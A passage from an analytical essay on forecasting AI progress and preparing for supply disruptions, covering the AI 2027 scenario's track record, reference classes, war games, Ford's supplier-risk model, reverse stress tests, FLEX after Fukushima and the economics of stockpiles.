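Progress was among the slowest on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software faults. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. AI also seemed to be speeding up research less than predicted, mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company reached a $500 billion valuation in October instead of June, as predicted.

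The result for METR's time horizons depended on which forecast the graders used. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in the graph the team originally shared, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the team's model at the time.

In all these explanations, the gap comes from slow benchmarks, a revised starting point or a mistake in a graph. None involves a war, a shortage or any other outside shock, so the 65% is evidence about the team's model of AI progress but only weak evidence of how much accuracy a forecast loses by leaving shocks out.

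The second-quarter update of 2026 put the pace at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. The measured pace rose during a half-year that included the Gulf war and the helium shortage that followed, the kind of outside shock that critics say the scenario omits. This fits the evidence that chipmakers kept working. But the team had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may account for part of the rise. The team's largest error was now in predicting how much the public cared about AI, and it suspected that it had chosen a poor measure.

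The cause of a gap determines how to extend the forecast. Suppose a scenario is about three months behind after nine months, a pace of roughly 65%, and has 24 months left to run. If a strike closed the laboratories for three months and work then returned to normal, the scenario will finish three months late. If progress is always slower than its author expected, the remaining 24 months will take about 37, and the scenario will finish 16 months late. The AI Futures Project extended the slower pace, which was reasonable given its explanations for the gap. At 65%, it calculated that the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

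### Reference classes and war games

Instead of listing possible shocks, a forecaster can look at how similar forecasts turned out. This method, called reference-class forecasting, grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy. The forecaster collects past projects of the same kind, divides each one's actual duration by its predicted duration, and multiplies the new project's predicted duration by these ratios to get a range.

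In an invented example, ten past projects took 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5 and 4.0 times as long as planned. Applying these ratios to a new forecast of 60 months gives a median of 81 months and a mean of 100. These delays are much longer than those in the first table because the past projects also had ordinary technical difficulties. The ratios include whatever went wrong, even if nobody had listed it beforehand, so a forecaster who uses them should not add a separate allowance for the same shocks.

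The difficulty is choosing the reference class. Past forecasts of general AI have erred in both directions. The AI Futures Project recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 moved his date to 2040. A later model by Tom Davidson gave 2040, but computing power and algorithms improved faster than he expected, and with new data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Adjusting a new forecast by Moravec's revision alone would add decades, while using only Davidson's would subtract about ten years. Factory or power-line construction would be a better class because many such projects have finished, but it can correct only the parts of an AI forecast that depend on building things.

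A reference class also has no ratio for a disaster that none of its projects experienced. War games can add such events through opponents' moves and chance. A player representing China looks for moves that the American side has not prepared for, while an author writing alone picks the most likely next step for everyone. The AI Futures Project has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times, usually with 8 to 14 players over four hours. Every game has included cyberattacks, and some have included invasions of Taiwan and world wars.

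The share of games with an invasion is an unreliable estimate of the probability of one. Players may prefer a dramatic move to a quiet one, and they don't have to live with the consequences. The sample is also small. For example, if 3 of 30 perfectly realistic games ended in a world war, the true chance could still be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

The games are also limited because each begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. By then the scenario has gone two years without a serious shock. The games can show how a war would affect the race that follows, but not whether an earlier war would have delayed the coder.

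Games are therefore more useful for finding shocks to put on the list, and for seeing how one shock leads to another, than for setting hazard rates. An organiser who also wants outside shocks can draw them at random between turns, using the same hazard rates as the simulation, so that players have to deal with events none of them chose, such as an earthquake or a banking crisis.

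## Preparing for failures without naming their cause

Losing a supplier has much the same effect whatever the cause, so a planner can start from the effect, such as having no supply of an input for 90 days. The planner then works out how long production could continue, what a stoppage would cost and what would shorten it.

The cause does matter when it also prevents the remedy. Ninety days without a chemical is a different problem if the war that stopped the supplier also closed the port where a replacement would arrive.

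### Ford's search for its weak points

In *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) describe how they planned for disruptions at Ford by starting from the effects instead of the causes. Ford made six million vehicles a year from 35 billion parts. About 1,400 companies supplied it directly, from some 4,400 sites, and there were up to ten tiers of suppliers between Ford and its raw materials. Ford's managers thought a conventional risk analysis of the direct suppliers' sites would take two or three years and be out of date by the time it was finished.

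The researchers therefore put off estimating probabilities until later. Their computer model removes one site for as long as it would take to recover. The model then calculates the response that would minimize Ford's losses, which may mean moving stocks, using other suppliers or idling some plants to keep others running. It records the loss, restores the site and removes the next one.

In its simplest form, the calculation minimises the total profit lost, which is the sum of f × l over all vehicle types, where l is the number of vehicles of that type lost and f is the profit on each. Stock, production and lost vehicles must together cover the demand for each type during the stoppage, and no plant can exceed its capacity.

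In an invented example, a company uses the same $5 sensor in its cars and vans. Each week it makes 3,000 cars, at a profit of $1,000 each, and 1,000 vans, at a profit of $3,000 each. The main sensor supplier stops for eight weeks. The company has 8,000 sensors in stock and can get 1,000 a week elsewhere, so it is 16,000 short of the 32,000 it needs. The missing sensors would have cost $80,000. If the company supplies the vans first, it makes 16,000 fewer cars and loses $16 million in profit. If it halves production of both, it loses $24 million.

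Ford's real results followed the same pattern. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 could stop without any effect on vehicle production, while 408 would have a very large effect. The loss from a stoppage was not correlated with how much Ford spent at the site, and some of the largest losses came from cheap, standard parts, including a sensor that Ford's purchasing staff had given little attention. Ford was also monitoring more than 400 sites whose failure would hardly matter. The paper's numbers are not entirely consistent, since it also gives 2,600 as the number of sites that would affect production, while its detailed count gives 1,761.

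The method needs an estimate of each site's recovery time, which suppliers tend to underestimate. The researchers therefore also calculated each site's time to survive, which does not depend on the supplier's estimate. For many sites it was less than a week, and Ford could concentrate on questioning those suppliers. A very long time to survive suggested that Ford was paying for more stock than it needed.

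Cheap parts are hard to protect even after a company has identified them as a risk. Ford buys so much from the makers of seats and instrument panels that it may be able to make them open a second factory. It has no such power over the maker of a cheap sensor, which may have few competitors because profits are small. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest using one standard part in several vehicles so that Ford becomes a more important customer. But until the supplier opens a second site, a failure at the first would stop production of more kinds of vehicle.

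The study uses a model to identify where Ford would lose most, but doesn't measure whether Ford lost less in later disruptions. Five of the nine authors worked at Ford, and an alliance between Ford and MIT paid for the work. Ford knew much less about its suppliers' suppliers. The model can remove several sites at once, but only if someone knows that those sites depend on the same plant.

### Starting from ruin

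A reverse stress test starts with a company's failure and works back to what could cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with a bad event, such as a deep recession, and calculates how much the company would lose. British regulators began to require reverse stress tests of banks and insurers after the 2008 financial crisis.

Suppose a manufacturer has $30 million in cash and can borrow another $30 million from its bank. It pays $10 million a month in wages, rent and interest even when it sells nothing. Its planners define ruin as being unable to make those payments, which would happen after six months without sales. They then look for anything that could stop sales for that long. The worst single failure they find, the loss of a specialised valve, would stop sales for four months, so the company seems safe.

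Next they look for combinations. If the bank withdrew its credit, the company would run out of money after three months, so losing the valve would ruin it. The two problems could easily happen together, because a bank may refuse to lend to a company that has stopped production. The company needs at least $10 million more in cash, or enough extra valves to shorten the stoppage by a month. Removing one supplier at a time would not have revealed this danger, because losing the valve alone does not ruin the company.

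The planners didn't need to know why the valves stopped coming, but they did have to think of the bank themselves, because a reverse stress test doesn't list what a company depends on. It also doesn't identify which causes of ruin are worth spending money to prepare for. A nuclear war, for example, would also ruin the manufacturer, but no reasonable amount of cash would help.

### Assumption-based planning

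Near the end of the Cold War, the American research organisation RAND was helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. The Army had been planning for one likely future by extending current trends, and the collapse of the Soviet empire made that look unwise. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) instead start with the plan and ask what has to be true for it to work.

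Assumption-based planning has five steps. Planners list the assumptions behind the plan, then identify those that a plausible event could break within the planning period. They choose signposts, events that would warn them that an assumption is failing. They take shaping actions to make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates the last two steps with the example of driving an unreliable car to a restaurant. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

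An AI company could apply this to a plan for a new data centre that assumes 50,000 processors will arrive next year. The whole plan depends on that assumption, and several events could make it false. Paying the supplier in advance might make delivery more likely. As a hedge, the company could keep old processors it had meant to sell, and it could adapt its software to run on another manufacturer's chips. Both hedges would help whether a war, a fire or an export ban stopped the delivery.

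Signposts depend more on the cause. If insurers stop covering ships bound for Taiwan, the company has some warning of a blockade but none of a fire. A late delivery is a sign of trouble from any cause, but by then the company has little time to act.

The most dangerous assumptions are often ones that nobody has written down. In late 2000, Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economy would keep growing. He was taken aback, but agreed that the company should consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had done so. The warning still had a modest benefit, as Dewar writes that the company was not entirely prepared but not entirely surprised.

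Dewar and colleagues acknowledged in 1993 that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works. They proposed judging the method by whether planners find it useful, and by that measure they called it a success. This is a weak test, because planners may like a method that does not improve their plans. The case for the method rests more on its logic. A company that assumes its processors will arrive cannot list every event that might stop them, but if it prepares for that one assumption to fail, it also prepares for many causes it never thought of.

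### Choosing a plan without agreed probabilities

RAND researchers also developed robust decision making for cases where people can't agree how likely each future is. Analysts use a computer to test each plan in many futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and try to improve it. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in the most likely one. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes a study that used the method to find a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies.

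One way to compare plans is by regret, the difference between what a plan costs in some future and what the best plan for that future would have cost. Suppose a company will need a certain part for five years. It loses $20 million for each month without the part, and its engineers would take six months to switch to a different one. The table shows invented costs in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets:

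| Plan | No interruption | 3-month interruption | 12-month interruption | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, no stock | 0 (0) | 60 (50) | 120 (75) | 75 |
| One supplier, three months' stock | 10 (10) | 10 (0) | 70 (25) | 25 |
| Two suppliers | 45 (45) | 45 (35) | 45 (0) | 45 |

Holding no stock is the cheapest plan if there is no interruption, which is what the company expects. It is also the cheapest on average if the chances of the three futures are 90%, 7% and 3%, at $7.8 million compared with $11.8 million for holding three months' stock. But a company that wants to limit its largest regret will hold three months' stock, because that plan's regret can't exceed $25 million.

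The company can also work out how likely an interruption must be for the stock to pay for itself. The stock costs $10 million and saves $60 million in an interruption of either length, so it breaks even when the chance of an interruption in the five years is one in six. If one manager puts that chance at 5% and another at 12%, they don't need to settle the disagreement, because buying the stock would lose money on average under either estimate. If they put it at 10% and 25%, their disagreement affects the decision.

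The largest regret depends heavily on which futures the analysts include. A far-fetched disaster counts as much as a likely one, so adding it can change the choice of plan. Analysts can seldom include every combination of uncertainties by hand. Convergence Analysis describes a study of advanced AI whose 14 uncertainties combine into more than 15 million scenarios. The researchers surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce these to four, but the result again depended on the expert forecasts that planners had hoped to avoid.

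### Portable pumps after Fukushima

The American nuclear industry has prepared on a large scale for an effect rather than a particular cause. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami cut off alternating-current power at Fukushima, so operators could no longer cool the fuel in three of the plant's six reactors. A year later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of alternating-current power combined with the loss of normal access to cooling water.

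The industry called its response FLEX, for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". A plant that loses power first uses its installed equipment and batteries. Workers then connect portable pumps and generators stored at the site. If the emergency continues, more equipment comes from two national centres, which the NRC says are in Memphis and Phoenix. *Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response*, from the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, states that a plant must be able to handle a catastrophic natural event that strikes all its reactors, "regardless of the cause". Nuclear Engineering International traces the idea to the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which American plants bought portable equipment to deal with large fires and explosions.

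NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* (2016) estimates the cost of the 2012 orders and related measures at $1.9 billion or $2.3 billion, depending on the rate at which it discounts future costs. The total includes instruments to monitor spent fuel pools, so FLEX alone cost somewhat less. An average site paid about $29 million at the start and $170,000 a year afterwards. The Nuclear Energy Institute puts the cost of all the industry's measures after Fukushima at more than $4 billion. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), a frequent critic of the industry, also cited a cost of several billion dollars but found the benefit difficult to assess.

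In August 2020, violent winds cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The NRC calculated that the chance of damage to the reactor core in such an event was 8 in 10,000, and that it would have been about ten times higher without FLEX. But the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* notes that the plant's own emergency systems kept working. The tenfold improvement is therefore a calculated estimate, because nobody had to use the portable equipment to save the reactor.

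The prediction depends on how reliable that equipment is. A tenfold reduction is possible only if FLEX fails in no more than about one in ten cases where the plant needs it. If it failed in three out of ten, it could cut the risk at most about threefold. Montecalvo (2020), in *NRC's audit results for the PWROG's FLEX OpE data collection and analysis*, reports draft industry figures in which portable diesel generators failed to start three times as often as similar installed ones, and failed while running five times as often. The NRC's auditors had doubts about the data because some of it came from before FLEX officially existed and it was unclear whether the generators had been tested under load. The figures also left out common-cause failures.

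Human error is another uncertainty. The NRC said it could not use its usual methods to estimate the chance of error in tasks such as moving a pump across a site and connecting it, so it asked experts for their judgement. FLEX probably makes American plants safer, since even an unreliable pump is useful when everything else has failed, but the size of the improvement is much less certain than FLEX's cost.

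### When a buffer pays

Portable pumps, stocks of parts, second suppliers and idle factories are all buffers. They cost money every year and are useful only when something fails. Suppose a buffer costs c a year, and the hazard rate of a stoppage is h per year. A stoppage costs L without the buffer and a smaller amount, M, with it. The buffer saves L − M in each stoppage, so on average it saves h × (L − M) a year. It pays when

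h × (L − M) > c

A preparation pays if the hazard rate multiplied by the loss avoided is greater than the yearly cost. The three months' stock in the regret table cost $10 million over five years, or $2 million a year, and avoided a loss of $60 million. It pays if the hazard rate is above 2/60, or 3.3% a year, which is one stoppage every thirty years on average.

The hazard rate in this rule includes every cause of a stoppage. Suppose the planners think a fire, a strike and an export ban each have a 1% chance a year of stopping the supplier. Protection against any one of them is worth only $0.6 million a year, so planners who consider each danger separately will reject the stock each time. Protection against all three is worth $1.8 million a year, which is still not quite enough to justify the stock. If the planners add another 1% for causes they haven't thought of, the stock is worth $2.4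 million a year and they should buy it.

The same reasoning gives the best size for the stock. An extra week of parts helps only if a stoppage lasts long enough to use it. Suppose stoppages have a hazard rate of 10% a year and their lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of two months. Each month of stock costs $0.67 million a year and saves $20 million if the company needs it. Adding stock pays as long as a stoppage has more than a one in three chance of outlasting the existing stock. With these figures, the company should hold about 2.2 months' supply. A company that the loss would bankrupt should hold more, because the rule is based on average results, which a company cannot rely on if a single stoppage could put it out of business.

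The rule also applies to FLEX. At 7% interest, an average site's initial $29 million comes to about $2.7 million a year over twenty years, or $2.9 million with running costs. If a melted core costs $100 billion (an illustrative figure), FLEX pays for itself if it lowers the chance of one by about 1 in 34,000 a year. At the past worldwide rate of about one such accident per 5,000 reactor-years, FLEX would need to prevent only about one in seven of them. The average American reactor may be safer than the world record suggests, in which case FLEX would have to prevent a larger share.

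### Second suppliers and spare capacity

A stock runs out, but a second supplier can keep delivering through a long stoppage. In the regret table, though, two suppliers cost $35 million more than the stock and save money on average only if a 12-month interruption is more likely than not. The threshold is this high because the engineers can switch to a different part within six months. If they could not switch at all, a 12-month interruption would cost $190 million with the stock, and a second supplier would save money on average if the chance of such an interruption over the five years were above 19%. Second suppliers are therefore most valuable for specialised parts, but they are also hardest to find for those parts.

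A second supplier may be less available than the contract suggests. When a large supplier fails, its other customers look for replacements at the same time. Kellogg Insight's *When Supply-Chain Disruptions Strike, Preparation Is Everything* describes a game-theory model of two firms that compete for a limited backup supply of the same component. In the model, a firm's success depends on the backup it arranged beforehand and how efficiently it uses that backup during the disruption. A firm that waits until the failure may find that its competitor has bought the whole backup supply.

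Spare capacity, such as an idle production line, can make up for a failed competitor or meet a sudden rise in demand, and unlike a stockpile, it does not run out. But owners are tempted to use it when business is good. In late 2026, the makers of computer memory had no idle lines left, although no factory had failed. A customer that wants spare capacity in an emergency has to pay to keep it idle the rest of the time.

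### Why firms hold too little

A firm deciding whether to buy a buffer compares the cost with its own losses, but a stoppage also costs its customers money. In Barrot and Sauvagnat's study, the customers lost more sales than the stricken suppliers did. Suppose the company with the three months' stock would lose $60 million in a stoppage and its customers another $90 million. The stock is worth its cost to society as a whole at any hazard rate above 1.3% a year, but to the company only above 3.3%. If the true rate is 2%, the stock would save $3 million a year in total, but only $1.2 million of that would go to the company, so it won't spend $2 million on the stock. A subsidy of a little over $0.8 million a year would make the purchase worthwhile for the company.

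Customers could pay for the stock themselves, but each would prefer that the others pay. They also can't easily check that a supplier has the parts it promised to keep.

Limited liability weakens the incentive further. Owners whose shares are worth $40 million can lose no more than that, so a stockpile is worth its cost to them only if the chance of a stoppage is above 5% a year. Managers also have little incentive, because at 2% a year there is a 90% chance that five years will pass without a stoppage, and a manager who spent $10 million on a stockpile will then look wasteful beside one who spent nothing. A firm also has less reason to stockpile if it expects the government to cap prices, because a cap would limit its profit from selling during a shortage.

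Simchi-Levi and colleagues cite research that found most firms do little to prepare for rare, severe disruptions. Simchi-Levi acknowledged in an interview with MIT News that companies are sometimes reluctant to pay for resilience, but said the same analysis also helps them find savings.

Firms can also buy too much at the wrong time. Once a shortage has begun, each company that fills its warehouse takes parts from others and raises the price. Buying the same stock in a year without a shortage does much less harm.

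### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

Governments spent heavily on buffers in these two years, mostly because of trade disputes. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements, some of which manufacturers need for powerful magnets. In July, the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. In December, the European Commission announced RESourceEU, a €3 billion plan that included joint purchasing and stockpiling of critical materials. In February 2026, the US government announced Project Vault, a critical minerals reserve worth about $12 billion, funded mostly by a government loan.

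For chips, governments paid mainly for new capacity. The United States raised its tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35% in July 2025. The next month it took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded.

A reserve like Project Vault can help regardless of what stops the supply. At an illustrative 5%, tying up $12 billion would cost $600 million a year. If the reserve would avoid an illustrative $10 billion of losses in a serious stoppage, it pays for itself when such stoppages happen more often than about once every 17 years. That frequency seems plausible for materials that one country has already restricted. The guaranteed price is meant to keep a second supplier in business even if Chinese producers cut their prices.

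The support for Intel is meant to create a second supplier of the most advanced chips. It would help little in the first year of a stoppage in Taiwan, because designers would still have to adapt their chips to Intel's process. Domestic factories are also not necessarily safer. Simchi-Levi told MIT News that the Ford data did not support the idea that moving suppliers closer to the market makes a supply chain more resilient, since risky suppliers were everywhere.

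Some measures protect one country at the expense of others. China's ban on helium exports in July 2026 kept more helium for its own users but added nothing to world supply. Taiwan's plan to hold a larger reserve of liquefied natural gas is a better model, as long as Taiwan buys the gas before a crisis. But a few extra days' supply is of little use in a blockade lasting months.

### Objections to buffers

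Planners often build buffers for the last crisis, as critics argue, but the last crisis sometimes returns. Chipmakers that stocked neon after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 were better prepared when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Planning for the effects of a failure, whatever its cause, also makes a buffer useful more widely. Equipment that American plants had bought in case of terrorist attacks became the basis for their response to a tsunami in Japan. Such a buffer still won't help with every failure. A portable generator would not have helped Amazon's engineers in October 2025, when a database's addresses disappeared. Companies therefore also need some protection that is not tied to a particular input, such as cash and staff who can improvise.

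A second objection is that public support makes firms less careful. Suppose a firm would have kept three months' stock, and the government then creates a public reserve of the same size. If the firm sells its own stock, taxpayers have paid for a reserve that leaves the total unchanged. Governments can reduce the problem by requiring firms to hold a minimum themselves, or by charging enough for emergency supplies that firms still prefer to hold their own. They can't remove it entirely, since few governments would let hospitals or power stations run out of supplies, even if their managers had kept too little stock.

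The Ford study suggests that duplicating every supplier, which would certainly be too expensive, is unnecessary. More than 60% of Ford's supplier sites could stop without affecting production, and some of the most dangerous parts were cheap to stock. Cost is a much stronger objection to duplicating a plant that makes advanced processors. A duplicate costs tens of billions of dollars and stands idle unless it takes business from the original. The choice is usually between running a second plant all the time at a higher cost and not having one.

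Some inputs can't be stored for long. Liquid helium boils off and escapes from its containers within weeks, and a grid can store only a little of the electricity it carries. AI processors last for years but lose value as newer ones appear. If a company keeps $1 billion of them in a warehouse, and they lose 30% of their value each year and financing costs another 5%, the stock costs $350 million a year. If the stock would prevent a $2 billion loss, it is worth holding only if the hazard rate is above 17.5% a year. The company would do better to install the processors and use them. For inputs like these, useful buffers include recycling, spare parts for existing machines and designs that work with more than one supplier's product.

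### Testing a plan with a story

A buffer can be large enough by every calculation and still fail when people try to use it. Suppose a data centre has generators and a contract for thirty days' fuel, and a planner writes out what would happen in a regional blackout. On the third day the generators need more fuel, but the supplier's pumps have no electricity, the drivers can't receive calls, and hospitals have priority for whatever the trucks can deliver. By writing this out, the planner learns that the data centre has about three days of protection rather than the thirty recorded in the spreadsheet.

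AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that people test their AI policy proposals by writing a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, they ask what happens next and whether every company and government is acting in its own interests. If they can't write such a scenario, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

The team found a flaw in its own plan by writing it into a scenario. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. While writing, the team realised that neither country could rely on the agreement without ways to check that the other was complying, and much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The team added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and changed its policy priorities for the present. Someone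 arguing for a treaty in general terms could easily have missed this, because they could call for verification without working out how to do it.

Writing a story can also expose bad analogies, such as the assumption that retraining workers, a common government response to automation, will also work for AI. If AI takes over all office work in the story, the author has to decide what the workers retrain for, how many such jobs there are, and how soon robots will be able to do them. Proposals to beat China in the race for advanced AI have a similar gap because they usually end at the victory. To continue the story, the author must decide what the winner does with a lead of perhaps a year.

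The AI Futures Project acknowledges that readers of a scenario can get stuck on minor details, and that writing one may make its author more confident without making the plan any better. The team thinks the biggest risk may be relying too much on one scenario, and it advises policymakers to choose policies that would also work in many others. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios for this purpose, each with two endings. They range from a long plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion. A policy that depends on fast progress and a growing economy would do badly in the plateau scenario, where investment dries up amid a trade war.

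One reader of the AI Futures post objected that a story in which everyone pursues their interests may be misleading because governments often act on impulse, citing American tariffs and export controls as examples. The team had already included a footnote asking authors to explain why anyone in the story acts against their interests. This lets readers see the exception, but an author still has to think of it, and impulsive decisions are hard to anticipate.

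The team also accepts that a convincing story is not enough to justify a plan. It compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which lets the client reject bad designs but doesn't guarantee a good building. An author who chooses all the events can make almost any plan succeed. A harder test is to let a critic choose which input disappears and for how long, and have the author write out, day by day, what would happen under the plan.
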